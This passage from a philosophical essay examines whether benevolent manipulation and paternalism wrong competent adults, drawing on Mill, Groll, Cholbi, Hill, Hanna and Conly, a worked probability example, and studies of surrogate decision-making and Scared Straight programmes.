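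The table applies each account to Irving, assuming that Tonya really is better off and that no honest method would have worked.

| Account | Verdict on Irving | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No wrong | Lasting fear or lost trust that costs Tonya more than she gains |
| Autonomy | Outweighable wrong | Wrong on balance if no later gain in autonomy can justify a loss now |
| Treating people as things | Outweighable wrong | Wrong on balance if it is never permissible to treat people merely as means |
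| Induced mistakes | Outweighable wrong | No wrong if his exaggeration only cancels an earlier mistake and mistakes are not bad in themselves |
| Other rights | Outweighable wrong if he misleads her | No wrong if he says only true things and infringes no other right |
| Vice | No fixed verdict | Whether he goes further than a good friend would |
| Cohen's view | No wrong simply because it is manipulation | Outweighable wrong if he deceives or exploits her |

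## The paternalism objection

The daughter whose father secretly pays off her debts could tell him that it was none of his business. People who manipulate others for their own good are open to the same complaint, on top of whatever is wrong with their methods. Spelled out as an argument, the complaint has three premises:

1. The influencer replaces the target's judgement with his or her own.
2. This treats the target as less competent than the influencer in a matter that is the target's to decide.
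3. Treating competent adults in this way wrongs them, even if the outcome is good.

If these claims are all true, benevolent manipulation wrongs competent adults even when it benefits them. The doctor who invents a risk of blindness seems to fit the argument well, since she makes sure that her own opinion of her patient's habits prevails. Irving can deny that he replaced Tonya's judgement, since she had already decided to leave. But most of the dispute is about why such treatment would wrong people who end up better off.

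### From Mill to Groll

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, finds two ideas in Mill's remarks. The first is that we shouldn't interfere with people's freedom to act as they want. That idea alone wouldn't count against Irving, because Tonya can walk out whenever she likes. The second is about methods. Mill rules out compulsion and control but allows us to reason with people, persuade them and entreat them, which suggests that he also objects to bypassing a person's will. On this reading, Irving may beg Tonya to stay away but may not inflate her fear.

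Mill defended his principle mainly by its results. He thought people usually know their own circumstances best and develop by making their own choices. Neither reason shows that paternalism wrongs people when it turns out well, because in a particular case the influencer may know better and the target may develop just as much. But some of Mill's language goes further than his reasons. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", he wrote, and a sovereign's decisions stand even when they are foolish. Joel Feinberg later defended a right of personal sovereignty. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Feinberg held that harm to which a person voluntarily consents is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

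In a 1793 essay, Immanuel Kant imagined a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats young children, who can't yet tell what is good for them. He called this the worst despotism imaginable, because people are entitled to seek happiness in whatever way seems best to them, so long as they leave others the same freedom. Kant was writing about rulers, but later Kantians apply the idea to individuals, holding that overruling an adult's decisions for her own benefit treats her as a mere means to her own good. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kantians already prohibit lying and force, the paternalist's main tools. The strictest of them would condemn the doctor's lie without appealing to paternalism.

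Seana Shiffrin gave the objection its modern form in 2000. On her definition, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's, in matters that are legitimately that person's to control, because they regard their own as in some respect better. Her definition is broader than Dworkin's because paternalists needn't be aiming at the person's good. It is also narrower, because it counts only treating a competent adult like a child, which excludes a father who forbids his ten-year-old to attend a deafening concert. Shiffrin calls paternalism both an intrusion and an insult, though the target of a paternalist who manipulates may never find out about the insult.

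In a 2011 book, Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism is insulting because it rests on a negative judgement about someone's ability to advance their own interests. The judgement may be about their reasoning, their willpower or how they manage their emotions, so the objection still applies to a doctor who doubts only her patient's willpower. Quong argues that acting on such a judgement denies an adult's status as a free and equal citizen.

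Turner disagrees in *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024). If the low opinion is well founded, it is hard to see how its content alone could make acting on it wrong. A woman who knows that her husband has no sense of direction doesn't deny his equality by taking the map. Turner thinks these worries are really about social status, since others may look down on the targets of paternalism. He also thinks paternalism suits the distant relationship between a state and its citizens better than it suits a friendship, which is nearly the reverse of Tsai's view that closeness can cancel the objection. Both may be partly right. A friend has more standing than an official to worry about Tonya, but his low opinion of her judgement will also hurt her more.

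Groll once held that paternalism is wrong because its motive is disrespectful, but by 2018 critics of that idea had more or less convinced him, and he appealed to a right instead. In his example, Fatima loves loud concerts and will probably lose her hearing if she keeps going without earplugs, so her friend Rob hides her car keys. This infringes her property rights, but Groll thinks that isn't the main problem. Suppose she has no car and Rob hides his own keys, knowing that she would take his car with or without permission. He still acts paternalistically, and Groll thinks he still wrongs her. Groll proposes that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, and that anyone else needs authorization to do so.

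A reader may well feel that Rob can do as he likes with his own keys, especially when his friend would take the car without asking. The right also seems too broad, since it would condemn presents and surprise parties. Groll answers that people normally have implicit authorization for these, and that partners give each other wide permission to look after one another. This explains the earlier cases quite well. The friend who fixes Tonya's car can assume that she will be pleased, while the father knew that his daughter wanted to pay her own debts. As Tonya's friend, Irving also has some permission to look after her, but it is hard to believe that it covers frightening her with exaggerations.

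Groll also points out that when we talk of "substituting" one judgement for another, we already assume that the decision belongs to somebody. A hockey coach who substitutes one winger for another takes nothing that belonged to the first. But when we complain that the doctor substituted her judgement for her patient's, we mean that she used it to make a decision that wasn't hers to make.

### Cholbi's three rational powers

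Most of these philosophers say little about why some paternalistic acts are worse than others. Cholbi tries to explain the difference by dividing practical reasoning into three powers. Recognition is the power to see an option as worth considering. Discrimination is the power to choose among the options one recognises. Satisfaction is the power to carry out the choice, which requires finding the means and sticking to them.

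He illustrates them with a mother, a recovered alcoholic, who wants her adult son not to drink. She could interfere with recognition by trying to keep him from ever seeing the appeal of alcohol, for example by choosing restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during advertisements and interfering with his friendships so that none of his friends drink. She could interfere with discrimination by exaggerating the dangers of alcohol. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could interfere only with satisfaction by concealing that a hard-drinking companion has called to invite him out. All three involve roughly the same amount of deceit by design, so any difference we see between them should come from the paternalism.

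Cholbi thinks the censorship is the worst and the hidden invitation the mildest, for two reasons. First, people's aims reveal more about who they are than their means do, since anybody who wants to stay sober and has the same resources faces much the same question about how to manage it. Second, control over which options someone considers brings control over the later steps. The mother who controls her son's options also controls what he can choose and what would count as carrying out his choice, so she comes closest to taking over his identity as an agent.

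The other reason is mistrust. When the mother censors, she treats her son as unfit even to think about drinking. When she exaggerates, she lets him think about it but doesn't trust him to weigh the true facts. When she hides the invitation, she accepts his decision and doubts only whether he will keep to it.

Cholbi concludes that a benefit large enough to justify interfering with recognition would also justify interfering with satisfaction, but not the other way round. A conscientious paternalist should therefore interfere with the least fundamental power needed to secure the benefit. The ranking holds only when the interferences concern the same end, since somebody might mind being kept from the church of his choice far more than being misled about brands of pasta. It also covers only the paternalistic part of the wrong. Tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall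 than lying to her about how good it is, even though the lie interferes with discrimination, a more fundamental power than the satisfaction that tying her up interferes with.

By this standard the doctor did worse than she needed to. If her patient already wanted to be fitter, she could have lied about something that affected only whether the patient followed through, such as by pretending that monthly check-ups were compulsory. The silent roommate resembles the mother who hides the invitation, except that the son had already decided not to drink. The roommate's friend had not made any decision, so the roommate interfered with more than her friend's follow-through.

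Irving is harder to classify. He wants Tonya to carry out her own decision, which concerns the power of satisfaction, but he does it by distorting her view of the danger, which concerns the power of discrimination. Cholbi allows that one act can interfere with more than one power. If we judge Irving by the more fundamental one, his interference is as serious as the doctor's. That seems too harsh, because he leaves Tonya with the goal she chose. The seriousness of an interference may depend as much on whose goal the influencer serves as on which power he interferes with.

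The argument from mistrust also has a gap. Suppose the mother hides alcohol from her son because addiction runs in the family, and she believes anyone with his genes would be at risk, however sensible. She interferes as thoroughly as she could, yet she doesn't have a low opinion of his judgement. Cholbi distinguishes the mistrust an act shows from the mistrust a person feels, but once we know her reasons, it isn't clear that censoring shows much mistrust of him in particular.

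### When the target really is unreliable

Cholbi anticipates the objection that many people do choose badly. If the patient is careless about health, the doctor's mistrust is accurate, and it is odd to fault an accurate opinion. He replies that people don't have to earn respect for their agency by using it well. Because people can choose badly, respecting only their good choices wouldn't be respecting their right to choose.

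Cholbi draws on Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect", which holds that once people pass a minimum threshold of competence, we should not let their further strengths and weaknesses count among our reasons for how we treat them. Cholbi compares this to judges' duty to set aside hearsay, even though it might be true. If someone falls below the threshold, the task changes from respecting their rational powers to protecting or restoring those powers, and this may permit measures that would otherwise be objectionable.

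This does answer the charge that opponents of paternalism have to fool themselves. The doctor may know that her patient is careless, as long as she doesn't treat that as permission to take over. But much now depends on where the threshold lies, and Cholbi admits that it can be hard to tell a person who is using her rational powers badly from one who has lost them. His example is again the son, now imagined as already an alcoholic.

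The comparison with judges also fits strangers better than friends. Someone who set aside everything she knew about your weaknesses would be a poor friend. A more plausible rule would let friends use what they know to decide what help to offer, such as keeping the wine at their own house, but not to decide whether to deceive you.

### Hill on benevolent lies

In *Autonomy and benevolent lies*, a chapter first published in 1984, Hill (2012) considers a lie that breaks no promise or professional duty, told by someone who neither intends nor expects any harm. There still seems to be some objection to it, but it isn't obvious what.

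Hill answers that people have a right of autonomy against other individuals, though not against the state. In the wording Stokke quotes, it is a right to make one's own decisions about matters deeply affecting one's life, without certain sorts of interference by others, provided certain conditions obtain. Such interference includes illegitimate threats, manipulation, and blocking or distorting someone's view of the options. The conditions allow for exceptions, so the right gives way when interference is necessary to avert a major disaster or to protect other, more stringent rights.

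In Hill's version of the roommate story, a woman conceals information so that her friend won't call an ex whom the woman considers bad for her. Hill concludes that this is manipulation and that only the prospect of a great disaster could justify it, so a merely disappointing boyfriend wouldn't be reason enough. In Tsai's version the man is abusive, and the exception may well apply, depending on how dangerous he is and how likely the friend is to go back. Irving can appeal to the same exception, but the doctor can't, because nothing disastrous will happen if her patient keeps sleeping slightly less than he should.

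This standard is demanding but usable. Its main weakness is the word "disaster", because worried people are quick to expect disasters and will be most tempted to use Hill's exception when they are least able to judge.

Clause (a) also limits the right to matters that deeply affect a person's life, so the right gives no reason to object to a friend who lies about whether there is any cake left. Some will accept this, but a person whose friends constantly manipulated her in small matters might have a serious complaint, even if no single lie concerned anything important.

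### Whether paternalism adds a wrong

If manipulation is already wrong, we can ask whether being paternalistic makes it worse. Stokke approaches the question by comparing two lies, each meant to prevent a death. In one, a householder lies to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. In the other, a husband who fears his wife may attempt suicide tells her there are no sleeping pills in the house, although there are.

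Most people accept the lie to the murderer. Anyone who finds the husband's lie harder to justify can't explain this by the size of the harm, since a life is at stake either way. Stokke considers one possible explanation, that we have a pro tanto duty not to interfere with people's decisions about their own lives, as well as a duty not to lie. This extra duty wouldn't protect the murderer, because his decision is about somebody else's life. But someone who finds both lies acceptable doesn't need it, and can say that Hill's roommate acts wrongly only because her lie prevents too little harm to justify it.

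The comparison is imperfect because the murderer is about to do something terrible and may have lost any claim to an honest answer. Suppose instead that the wife is well, but her suicidal brother has asked her to bring him something to help him sleep. Her husband tells her there are no pills. He is now lying to an innocent person to save someone else. Would the same lie be worse if she were the one in danger?

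If her despair is likely to pass and is clouding her judgement, it is hard to see why her husband's lie would be worse than the one about her brother. But suppose she is terminally ill, has thought about it clearly for months, and wants to make the decision herself. Then the lie does seem worse, most likely because her husband has taken a decision that was hers. If so, paternalism adds a wrong to deception, but only when the person deceived is competent to decide.

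Stokke also describes a case of paternalism without deception. Alan asks his boss, Burt, for a break to smoke a cigarette. Burt thinks Alan would be better off not smoking and says there's no time, although both know there is plenty. Burt's lie doesn't deceive Alan, but Alan can still object that whether he smokes is his own decision.

If manipulation and paternalism are both wrong because they violate autonomy, someone who accuses Irving of both may be counting the same wrong twice. The accusations are separate if manipulation is wrong because it is insincere or misleading.

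Acting for Tonya's sake could make Irving's conduct worse in one respect, even though frightening her for money would be much worse overall. Cholbi holds that a paternalistic act belongs to two moral kinds at once, help and intrusion. It has something in its favor as help that a swindle lacks, but it also has a fault that a swindle may lack, because the paternalist thinks he knows better than Tonya how she should live, and a swindler needn't think that.

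### Hanna and Conly in defence of paternalism

Jason Hanna, in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), argues that nothing is distinctively objectionable about paternalism. In his view, the fact that an intervention would advance a person's interests always counts in its favor, and the intervention is permissible when it serves her best interest, all things considered, and wrongs no third party. He sets aside interests that shouldn't count in general, such as sadistic ones.

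The philosopher Andrew Cohen (not the Cohen who regards manipulation as a social lubricant) sets out Hanna's replies to the charge that paternalism is insulting in a review of *In Our Best Interest*. Hardly anyone still feels insulted by seat belt laws. Professors who make adult students hand in drafts and pharmacists who refuse to sell certain drugs without a prescription both assume that capable adults will sometimes act imprudently. Hanna also points out that we restrain people from treating others unjustly and don't think this insults their sense of justice. If it isn't disrespectful to doubt that people will reliably be just, it is hard to see why it would be disrespectful to doubt that they will reliably be prudent.

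Hanna also attacks the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Feinberg would have let the state require motorcyclists to take a safety course, then left them to decide whether to wear a helmet. Hanna asks what justifies requiring the course. If the riders' own interests justify it regardless of their wishes, then paternalism is acceptable after all. If their interests can't justify overriding their wishes, the state may not require the course either, since some riders would prefer to decide without it.

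These arguments are strong against anyone who thinks paternalism is always disrespectful, but they do less to justify manipulation. In his chapter on manipulation, Hanna argues that manipulators typically make people deliberate worse, by leading them to act on bad reasons or overlook relevant ones. He concludes that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein favor aren't manipulative. This defends placing healthy food at eye level by denying that it is manipulation, but it doesn't help justify the doctor's lie, which plainly makes her patient deliberate worse. Hanna's principle might still permit the lie if it served the patient's best interest, but it probably didn't, since she could have tried a frank talk or a referral to a trainer first.

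Andrew Cohen objects that some people reasonably want the freedom to fail. A smoker may hope to avoid cancer and still prefer being free to smoke and take the consequences to having others remove the choice. She understands her interests but doesn't accept that her welfare gives other people a reason to manage her. Hanna could answer that if the smoker cares so much about this, leaving her alone is part of her best interest. But then the doctor would have to find out whether her patient is such a person before lying, and she could hardly do that without revealing that she might lie.

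In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) goes further and argues that autonomy is not valuable enough to justify letting people ruin their lives. If a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and he won't believe a warning, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary choices are like his. People put off joining pension plans they know are good for them, nearly all drivers think they are better than average, and about 20% of American adults were still smoking when she wrote, despite decades of warnings. She would ban cigarettes, shrink restaurant portions and limit personal debt. She sees no disrespect in estimating people's abilities accurately and acting accordingly.

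Smoking turned out to be a poor example of gentler methods failing, since the American rate had fallen below 12% by 2022 without a ban. The evidence on pensions and overconfidence is harder to dismiss, and it supports the claim that people often choose poor means to their own ends. Conly doesn't want to go further than that, because she rejects imposing ends on people.

Conly agrees that nudges are manipulative when they exploit people's biases, but she doesn't think this makes them wrong. Her objection is that they combine the drawbacks of prohibition and of leaving people alone, because nudgers don't trust people's judgement and yet leave them free to smoke. She prefers open prohibition by an elected government, and says she does not want private individuals interfering in one another's lives. So even if she is right about autonomy, her argument does little to justify a doctor or friend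 who manipulates someone in secret.

### Manipulation and compulsion

Defenders of manipulation can reply to Conly that manipulators leave people freer than legislators do. A customer can still reach past the salad for the chips, and Tonya can still go back to her partner. If compulsory seat belts are acceptable, they can argue, milder influence should be even more acceptable.

Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a passage in which Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch resist this inference. They accept some compulsory paternalism, including seat belt laws, but suspect that shaping people's choices may be "more insidious" than constraining them openly. They ask us to imagine highly effective subliminal messages. Such messages would leave every option formally open, yet few people would consider them gentler than a law.

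Suppose Irving had locked the front door. Tonya would have lost an option, but she would have known who took it and could have argued with him, called for help or climbed out of a window. She would also have kept her own opinion of her ex-partner. Instead, he leaves the door unlocked and frightens her out of wanting to use it, and she doesn't know there is anything to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about lies, which can make an option harder to take while hiding the difficulty from the person.

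None of this makes manipulation generally worse than compulsion. Most people would rather have a friend exaggerate than lock them in, and being confined is frightening and humiliating in itself. How much freedom manipulation leaves depends on how easily the target could notice the influence and resist it. Someone who puts the salad at eye level leaves people a great deal of freedom, while the doctor leaves the patient very little, because no one can disregard a risk of blindness they believe is real.

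### Weakness of will

Soft paternalists can defend some interference without rejecting the objection, because people don't always decide competently. The usual example is weakness of will, which Conly treats as a failure of knowledge. Conly argues that even the keenest smoker would refrain if he knew that this particular cigarette would kill him, so the ordinary smoker must know the danger only in a sense, as Aristotle's drunk knows the verses of Empedocles he recites.

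Soft paternalism doesn't cover a lie that leaves the patient less informed, though the doctor could argue that a vivid false danger might motivate a patient who knows that exercise matters but can't feel it. Suppose a rescuer kept Mill's man off the damaged bridge by convincing him that there were wolves on the far side. The man would be safe, but he would have turned back without making an informed choice about the danger he was in. If the real risks of inactivity seem remote to the patient, the doctor can try to make those risks vivid.

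A different defence appeals to the target's own values. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes overruling people by somebody else's values from overruling them by their own deeper values, and argues that the latter is easier to justify. He imagines a man who has just been paralysed in a riding accident and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, the man had considered such an accident and told his wife he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. A junior doctor thinks the request comes from the trauma and not from the man himself.

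Tonya's earlier decision might similarly show what she really values. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a healthy man's guess about how he would feel if paralysed is not obviously more authentic than what he says once he is paralysed. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 against confusing what someone chooses with what he would choose if he were something he is not. Even if Irving is right about Tonya's values, that supports only his goal. He would still have to show that the way she values her safety makes her willing to be misled about it.

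Stokke tests whether weakness of will supports trickery in particular by changing the story of the father who pays his son $50 for each drug test he passes. In Stokke's version, the father falsely says that the boy's grandmother has promised the money. The son's weakness and the incentive are the same in both versions. The weakness may justify offering a reward, but it gives the father no reason to offer a fake one.

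Sometimes, though, honesty would defeat the purpose. The mother in Cholbi's example could tell her son about the invitation and ask him not to go, but hearing about it might break his resolve. He has decided not to drink and hasn't changed his mind, and she hides a temptation without altering his beliefs about alcohol. People do much the same when they hide biscuits from dieters. If weakness of will ever justifies trickery, it does so in cases like this, and perhaps only when the stakes are high enough and the person hasn't asked to be told about such invitations.

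Like the mother, Irving has the excuse that he is protecting a decision already made. But he changes what Tonya believes about the danger, though her problem was sticking to her decision. Her weakness did not justify frightening her if a phone call every evening would have helped her stick to it. If nothing else would have worked, his best defence is the danger she was in.

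## The argument that the influencer may be mistaken

Irving's defence depends on his being right. He could be wrong about how dangerous the man is now, about whether Tonya's wish to go back will pass, or about whether fear will keep her away. If he had told her openly what he thought, she could have corrected him, since she knows the man far better than he does. By frightening her, Irving gets the decision he wants without hearing her answer, and she has to live with any mistake he has made.

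The argument starts from the claim that people usually know their own circumstances and values best. Manipulation prevents them from using this knowledge to correct the influencer's mistakes. The argument doesn't rely on the value of respect or autonomy, so someone who thinks only results matter can accept it.

### Mill on who knows best

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill writes that about their own feelings and circumstances, even the most ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions" about what is good for people. These may be false, and Mill thinks that even when they are true, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply them to a particular person. For example, a doctor may be right to presume that most people do better with more sleep, but not know that her patient stays up late because it is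 the only time his daughter can call from abroad.

Mill also says that other people care less about a person's good than the person does, but he makes an exception for "strong personal attachment". This exception would cover Irving and the roommate, as well as mothers, whom Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, says Mill has forgotten. Mill makes no such exception to his claim about knowledge, and he is right not to, because people can care a great deal about a friend and still not know what she wants.

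For Mill, the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that the public will probably interfere "wrongly, and in the wrong place". A majority only has to judge its own interests when it decides whether to allow conduct that affects its members, but when it decides how somebody else should live for her own good, it has at best an opinion about her interests and often just follows its own tastes. Mill's examples include the Puritans, who tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre. He considers the reply that the public could interfere only with conduct that all human experience has condemned, but doubts that any public has ever limited itself in this way.

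Mill was writing about law and public opinion. His argument is stronger against manipulation, because people who don't know they are being steered can't point out the influencer's mistake.

### A rule of thumb against manipulation

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, applies Mill's argument to manipulators. He asks what would be wrong with manipulation if only people's welfare mattered, so that an insult to their autonomy counted only if it made them feel worse. He answers that manipulators usually know too little about the target's situation, tastes and values, and interfere with the decision of the one person who does know. On this view, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that generally works well but sometimes leads to serious errors. It can fail when the manipulator is well informed and wants what is best for the target.

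Sunstein imagines a manipulator who resembles an ideal parent, knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes. If welfare is all that matters, he says, we should celebrate such a person, after allowing for any distress people feel when they realise they are being manipulated. Anyone who still objects must either think manipulation is wrong for some reason besides the risk of error, or have failed to set that risk aside.

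Sunstein doubts that many real manipulators are selfless or well informed. He accepts that manipulation might still improve welfare when there is no time to persuade, when the target lacks the capacity to decide, or when frightening pictures on cigarette packets save lives that plain facts would not.

A rule of thumb against manipulation may explain what is wrong with it even when it turns out well. A driver who shuts his eyes for five seconds on a busy road does something wrong even if he hits nobody. Irving may similarly have been reckless with Tonya's life, though he happened to be right about it. Recklessness also depends on the alternatives. We excuse an ambulance driver for speeding, and Irving might deserve the same excuse if Tonya was about to leave for her ex-partner's house and wouldn't listen.

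### A worked example

Suppose an aunt often has a view about which of two jobs, flats or courses her nephew should choose. In half of these decisions, he knows something she doesn't, such as that he could never work with the manager at one of the firms. He can tell when he has such knowledge, and it leads him to the right option 95% of the time. In the other half, he has nothing to go on, so he follows his aunt's advice if she gives it openly. She is right 80% of the time in both halves.

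Suppose an influencer is right about which option is best for a man 80% of the time, and he has relevant knowledge of his own in half of the decisions. If she always succeeds in manipulating him, he ends up with the right option 80% of the time. If she advises him openly, he chooses correctly 95% of the time when he has this knowledge and 80% of the time when he doesn't, which averages 87.5%. Open advice does better because he can overrule her when he knows more and otherwise follow her.

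This assumes that he does whatever he concludes he should do. Suppose instead that he sometimes fails to act on a right conclusion but always acts on a wrong one, which is plausible because the wrong conclusion is often the comfortable one. If he fails to act on a fraction *f* of his right conclusions, open advice produces the right outcome 87.5% × (1 − *f*) of the time. This falls below manipulation's 80% once *f* exceeds 7.5/87.5, or about 8.6%. (If he fails just as often to act on his wrong conclusions, the threshold is 10%, because with two options, failing to take the wrong one means taking the right one.) Many people who have resolved to exercise more will recognise a failure rate well above 10%, so for choices like the patient's, open advice could easily lose its advantage.

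The nephew may also be overconfident. In some of the decisions where he knows nothing useful, he might ignore his aunt and follow a hunch that is no better than a coin toss. The success rate of open advice would fall to 80% only if he did this in half of those decisions. If he does it in a quarter of them, open advice succeeds 83.75% of the time, and manipulation does equally well once he fails to act on about 4.5% of his right conclusions.

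His aunt's overconfidence is more dangerous, because he can't correct it. If she believes she is right 95% of the time, she will calculate that manipulation and open advice would both succeed 95% of the time. She will then see even the slightest weakness of will in him as a reason to manipulate him, although she is still right only 80% of the time.

| Change to the example | Right outcomes with manipulation | Right outcomes with open advice |
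|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 87.5% |
| He fails to act on 20% of his right conclusions | 80% | 70% |
| He follows a worthless hunch in half the decisions where he knows nothing | 80% | 80% |
| She is right 68% of the time | 68% | 81.5% |
| She is right 98% of the time | 98% | 96.5% |

He may also find out that she manipulated him. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of this, and that afterwards he never takes her advice again and guesses whenever he has no knowledge of his own. His success rate in later decisions would fall from 87.5% to 72.5%, which means three fewer right outcomes over twenty decisions, or an expected loss of 0.3. To outweigh this, manipulation would have to improve his chances in the present decision by more than 30 percentage points, which it could do only if he would otherwise have failed to act on about 43% of his right conclusions. This loss does not arise with a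 stranger who will never meet him again, so the argument counts more against manipulation by his aunt than by a stranger. That result is uncomfortable, since most people would rather be manipulated by the aunt.

The example counts all mistakes as equally bad, but they aren't. If Irving keeps Tonya away from a man who has changed, she loses a relationship, but if she goes back to a man who hasn't, she may lose her life. An influencer who errs only on the safe side could therefore do good even if he is often wrong. Still, Tonya can also see that one mistake would be much worse, and Irving can point this out to her honestly.

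A cleverer aunt would find out what her nephew knows before manipulating him. If she could learn everything he knows, she would get 87.5% without relying on his willpower. So the argument is mainly against manipulating people before finding out what they know. In practice, though, she can ask only about what occurs to her, and he may not realise that the manager matters until he hears which job she has in mind.

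### How well people predict what others want

The aunt's 80% is an invented figure. The largest body of real figures comes from medicine, where relatives and doctors often have to decide for patients too ill to decide for themselves. Researchers call these decision-makers surrogates. They aren't manipulating anyone, but like a benevolent manipulator, they need to know what another person would want.

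*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in various imagined situations, then separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and more than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

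If the aunt were right only 68% of the time, manipulation would do better than open advice only if her nephew failed to act on more than about 17% of his correct conclusions.

Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates understand the particular patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that surrogates correctly predicted 76.5% of patients' choices about hypothetical strokes. They were right 96% of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, but only because nearly everyone wanted the drug. They identified just one of the five patients who would have refused it. Mill warned against this kind of presumption. It was true of most patients but failed for the unusual ones, who most needed somebody to understand them.

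More recently, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners themselves said. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% gave exactly the right answer. About 42% were wrong about whether it was important to their partner to choose where to die, and 27% were wrong about resuscitation. The best score, 81%, was on whether the partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if there was little hope of recovery. Almost 95% of the respondents said they would forgo it themselves, so people could have done better by always assuming that their partner would too.

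In this study, people who thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got, on average, about half a question more right, out of three, than people who said they didn't. But confident people still often made errors, and in another study, of African-American dialysis patients, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

Doctors are probably worse than relatives at predicting patients' wishes. Meier and colleagues cite evidence that surrogates may be more accurate than physicians. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, mentions a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. That figure reflects poor record-keeping as well as poor understanding, so the doctors' own guesses may have been more accurate.

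All this evidence concerns extreme decisions, most of them imaginary, and patients may be unsure what they would want. Results also vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies in which agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of them, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss his or her values. Most importantly, the studies measure knowledge of people's preferences, while a paternalist may claim to know their interests. The doctor can be right that her patient should exercise even if she is wrong about what he wants. But if she says she is only helping him get what he wants, as weak paternalists do, she is claiming to know his preferences, and husbands and wives often misjudge each other's.

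### Projecting one's own preferences

These errors arise partly because people expect others to want what they want themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that older people believed they should follow their partner's wishes when deciding for them, but couldn't entirely put their own wishes aside.

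Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied the same tendency in paternalists. In 2018 they let 303 people in Cologne decide which options a stranger would have. One menu offered €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months. Participants could advise the stranger against an option or remove it, and gained nothing either way. They removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time, and they generally thought their restrictions helped.

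Several days earlier, the participants had made similar choices for themselves. Among those who removed options, the most patient allowed strangers to take about €1 less today than the least patient did. Participants also misjudged what strangers would choose if left alone. The least patient expected strangers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected. Because of such errors, 29.5% of the most patient quarter imposed restrictions that affected more people than they realised, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling participants how others had actually chosen didn't remove the bias.

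The patient participants could reply that patience is better, since anyone who picks the least patient option on that menu gives up €9 out of €15. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the strangers were better off. But even if the participants were right about patience, they misjudged how other people would choose, and this affected what they did.

The researchers also asked about taxes in Switzerland, which participants living in Germany would not have to pay. Smokers supported tobacco taxes less than non-smokers did, and frequent binge drinkers were less supportive of alcohol taxes. If people wanted to save others from weaknesses they knew in themselves, these groups might have supported the taxes more.

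Removing a stranger's options is different from manipulating a friend, and the participants did consider what strangers wanted. They were stricter with impatient people who said they regretted their impatience than with those who said they were happy with it. This suggests that paternalists will use information about the target if they have it. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, found that they don't use it as fully as one might hope. In one experiment, participants could choose for another person between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average, and some of them knew which option that person would have picked with full information. When both parties preferred the safe option, participants who intervened imposed it 79.6% of the time. When both preferred the lottery, they imposed it only 52.2% of the time and otherwise imposed the safe option, which neither party preferred,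 perhaps because they didn't want to be responsible for a loss.

### Right about the goal, wrong about the method

Almost everyone agrees that teenagers are better off staying out of prison. "Scared Straight" programmes in the United States took young offenders and children at risk of offending to see prison life and meet inmates, in the hope of deterring them from crime. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* reviews nine trials from 1967 to 1992, with 946 participants, almost all male. Researchers assigned participants, randomly or nearly so, to either a prison visit or no programme.

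The visits increased offending. In the seven trials with usable official records, the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high among those who had visited (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30 in every 100 would have offended without a visit, about 42 in 100 would have offended after one. The visits still appeared harmful when the reviewers left out a trial with poor randomisation, another that had lost many of its participants, or both.

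These trials are old, they involved teenagers, and they don't show why the visits backfired. It also isn't clear that the programmes were manipulative. Showing someone a real prison is closer to giving a vivid warning, unless the inmates exaggerated how bad it is. So the trials don't prove that frightening people for their own good generally fails.

They do show how easily well-meaning adults can do harm without noticing. Some of the teenagers would have offended anyway and others would have stayed out of trouble, so the organisers could not have detected the effect by watching only their own visitors. They needed a comparison group. Even after research had cast doubt on the programmes, they remained in use, according to Cochrane. Irving has no comparison group. If Tonya stays away, he will probably credit the fear he caused, though she might have stayed away anyway. If she goes back, he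 may never know whether he caused it.

### Choices with no best option

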